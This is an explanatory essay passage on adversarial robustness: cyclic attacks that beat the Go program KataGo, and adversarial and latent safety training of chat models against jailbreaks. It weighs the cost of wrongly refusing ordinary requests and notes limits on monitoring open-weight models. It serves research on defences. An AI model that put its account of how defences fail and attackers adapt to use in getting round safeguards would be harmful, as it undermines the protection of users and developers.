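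In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both December opponents to the training data. By May, the training run had used about 8,000 more GPU-days, most of them on ordinary self-play. But Tseng and colleagues needed only about 300 GPU-days to adapt an older cyclic opponent to beat the May network in most games.

Given enough search, the nine-round defender lost only a few percent of its games against the opponents it had trained on, including those from the earliest rounds. Attacking it also took more compute. The new cyclic opponent did well when the defender used 512 visits but won just 4% of games at 4,096. Extra search helped much less against the ninth-round opponent, whose win rate fell only from 59% to 42% when the defender searched 16 times as much.

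The defender gained this partial protection but became somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the original 2022 network beat the nine-round defender in 66% of games, a difference of about 115 points on the Elo scale, which converts win rates into ratings. According to an estimate on KataGo's training site, doubling the computing speed adds 150 to 250 points, so the defender would need roughly one and a half times as much search to catch up. The defender spent part of its training on games against a weak, strange opponent, which did little for its ordinary play. This loss was not inevitable, because a perfect player would be both strong and robust.

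People barely notice the differences between the cyclic attacks, and the same simple reply works against all of them, but the networks had to learn each variation almost separately. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself has little incentive to explore such positions.

They still think that a large enough collection of attacks might produce a robust program. Finding attacks was the bottleneck, taking 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them. They suggest looking for faster attack methods, or training against a varied population of opponents instead of a single one.

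### Newer programs and old opponents

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested a network with seven convolutional blocks and three transformer blocks, trained on a million games by strong human players. In games started from 24 positions that already contained a cyclic group, the original cyclic opponent beat this network 23.9% of the time, compared with 70.4% for a purely convolutional network trained in the same way.

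This is a real improvement at recognising rings, but Ju and colleagues did not retrain the opponent against their network, and testing only against the original opponent can be misleading. The pure transformer of Tseng and colleagues lost only 2.5% of games to the original opponent but 78% to a retrained one, even though it used 128 times as much search against the retrained one. The two transformer results against the original opponent are also hard to compare, because Ju and colleagues started with the ring already on the board, while Tseng's opponent had to build it.

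KataGo has also moved to transformers, according to *Transformers are here*, an announcement by the Go analysis service AI Sensei. Volunteers have contributed stronger networks to KataGo's training run as recently as April 2026. The run rates these networks by having them play against each other, which doesn't show how they would do against an opponent trained to exploit them. Tseng's transformer was fairly small, and the researchers did not rule out that a much deeper one would overcome the cyclic weakness. No one seems to have published a test of the newer networks against freshly trained opponents.

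*Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025) moves the contest from Go to language. Language models write programs for both sides of a puzzle in which a defender guards a password. The procedure rejects any defender that can't answer harmless questions, since a defender could otherwise keep the secret by refusing to speak. Within ten iterations, the new defenders stopped every attacker in a fixed set that had beaten earlier levels of the puzzle. As in Go, stopping known attackers was fairly easy, but the result doesn't show how the defenders would do against attackers developed specifically to beat them.

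### Safety training for chat models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a harmful answer anyway. The attacker can type anything, so no norm ball or set of rules limits the attack.

In adversarial safety training, people or programs search for inputs that make the current model give harmful answers. After a person or another model confirms that an answer is harmful, the developers pair the input with a refusal. They fine-tune the model on these pairs, usually mixed with ordinary conversations so that it stays helpful. They can then repeat the search on the new model.

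According to *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026), this kind of training generalises poorly. Models that have learned to refuse particular requests can fail when someone rephrases those requests or finds a new kind of attack. The Go programs had similar trouble with new versions of the ring, but language offers far more ways to vary an attack.

An evaluation also has to weigh the success rate of attacks against wrongly refused requests, because a model that refuses everything is safe but useless. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. If retraining reduces the attacks' success rate from 50% to 10%, it prevents 40 harmful answers a day. If it also raises the share of ordinary requests that the model refuses from 1% to 1.5%, the model wrongly refuses about 5,000 more requests a day, or 125 for every harmful answer prevented. That could be worthwhile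 if the harmful answers would help someone build a weapon, but not if they would merely be rude.

Wrong labels can make this problem worse. For example, a program might keep rewriting a request for help with poisoning someone until the model answers, and end up with a harmless question about how to treat poisoning. If the program still pairs that question with a refusal, the model learns to refuse people who need urgent help.

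### Attacks inside the model

A cheaper method, latent adversarial training, leaves the request alone and changes the model's internal representation of it. Let $h(x)$ be the list of numbers that an intermediate layer computes for a harmful request $x$. The program looks for a change $\epsilon$ to these numbers that makes the rest of the model produce harmful content. It then trains the model to refuse while the same change is in place. With a limit $\rho$ on the size of the change, this is roughly

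$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}L\big(\theta,\,h(x)+\epsilon,\,\text{refusal}\big)\Big],$$

where the loss $L$ is high when the model is unlikely to refuse. This is the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues again, with a norm ball around the internal representation instead of the pixels.

Attacks are harder to search for in text than in a model's internal numbers. A program can't change a word by a tiny amount, so it has to try many separate wordings. The internal numbers vary continuously, so the program can follow the gradient. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that latent training, which attacks the internal numbers, makes adversarial training practical on a large scale, whereas generating attacks as text takes a lot of computation and can never cover every possibility. Tseng and colleagues also mention latent training as a possible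 way to speed up the search for attacks in Go.

Choosing the radius $\rho$ presents the same difficulty as choosing the pixel budget did for the shifted digit. A jailbreak's internal representation may be far from that of a plain request with the same harmful meaning, while the representation of a harmless request on the same subject may be very close to it. Suppose the jailbreak is at distance 5 from the plain request and the harmless request is at distance 3. Training with a radius of 2 misses the jailbreak, but training with a radius of 5 also makes the model refuse the harmless request.

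Labels are also harder to check when an attack changes the model's internal state instead of the input text. A person can notice that a rewritten request has become harmless, but nobody can read a list of several thousand numbers and tell what request it represents, or whether any text could produce it. Part of the training may therefore defend against internal states that no real input would cause.

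Training on text has the advantage that an attacker could type every example. The earlier results on reward models also favour text, since training on inserted text also protected against small numerical perturbations, but the reverse was not reliably true. Those perturbations differed from the ones used in latent training of chat models, so the comparison is only suggestive. Latent training can partly compensate for its weakness by using more attacks, because each one takes so little compute.

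*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, a recent method, tries to widen the protection. It searches for internal changes that turn refusals into answers across many harmful requests at once, so the attack doesn't depend on one particular harmful answer. It was evaluated on jailbreaks, wrong refusals and general usefulness, and reports better robustness with no loss of usefulness. Results in Go suggest also developing new jailbreaks against the retrained model and measuring how much of the improvement remains.

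*Latent Personality Alignment* trains on fewer than 100 statements about beneficial character traits and no harmful requests. Earlier latent methods used over 1,000 times as many examples. On six collections of harmful requests, the trained model's refusal rate was 2.6 times the baseline's. It is encouraging that such a small training set had an effect on requests unlike anything in it. But if 2.6 is the ratio of the average rates, the baseline refused at most 38% of the requests. A rise from 20% to 52%, for example, would still leave almost half of the harmful requests answered.

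### Where the theory's assumptions fail

In theory, an attacker can succeed at most $\ell$ times against a learner that keeps correcting itself, where $\ell$ is the Littlestone dimension of the hypothesis class. The guarantee for a model that developers have stopped updating also requires a "stationary" attacker, which Montasser and colleagues define as one that doesn't learn or adapt over time.

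That last assumption clearly fails in Go. The nine-round defender does well against the opponents it has met, roughly as the theory predicts, but loses to an opponent trained after the defender was frozen. Montasser and colleagues point out that ordinary adversarial training has no formal guarantee even against future attacks by the same program. They cite Schmidt and colleagues (2018), who found that image classifiers trained against projected gradient descent did not generalise well to later attacks of the same kind.

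If the defender keeps learning, the attacker is free to change, but the limit on successful attacks then depends on the size of the hypothesis class. KataGo's 2022 network has 40 blocks with 256 channels each, or roughly 50 million parameters. If each parameter is stored in 16 bits, there are at most $2^{800\text{ million}}$ different networks with this architecture. The Littlestone dimension is at most the base-2 logarithm of that number, or 800 million. KataGo's public training run has played about 95 million training games since November 2020, and it could have lost all of them without exceeding this limit. The true dimension may be much smaller, but a finite bound is of little practical use if it could be near this size.

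The bound also assumes a learner that makes the best possible use of each correction by tracking every hypothesis that fits the corrections so far. Gradient descent adjusts a single network and isn't guaranteed to use corrections this well. In Go, the defender also has to infer which of its moves to change, because the final score is an exact label for the whole game but doesn't identify the mistake.

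Forgetting explains much less of the failure. The nine-round defender usually beat all of its earlier opponents, which Tseng and colleagues attribute to training data that still included games from every previous round. It still lost some games to them, particularly when it used very little search. But its main weakness was that what it learned about one kind of ring didn't carry over to the next.

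For chat models, the attacker also changes, and the class is even larger. By the same calculation, a model with 100 billion parameters would have a limit 2,000 times as high as KataGo's. It is less clear whether these models retain what they learned from old attacks, because later training for other purposes might weaken it even if developers leave those attacks in the training data. The failures on rephrased requests don't show whether this happens, because a model can still respond correctly to the old wording and fail on the new one.

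Chat models also violate the theory's assumption that every input has a definite correct answer, which holds in Go. People disagree about which requests a model should refuse, so there may be no model that gets all of them right. In that case, the theory's limit on successful attacks no longer applies in its simple form.

Finally, retraining against a successful attack requires someone to notice it. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating a defender while its attackers are still learning. A company that runs a chat model on its own servers can try to do this by monitoring conversations. If the company publishes the model's parameters, attackers can practise on private copies. The company won't see those attacks, and it can't update copies already downloaded.
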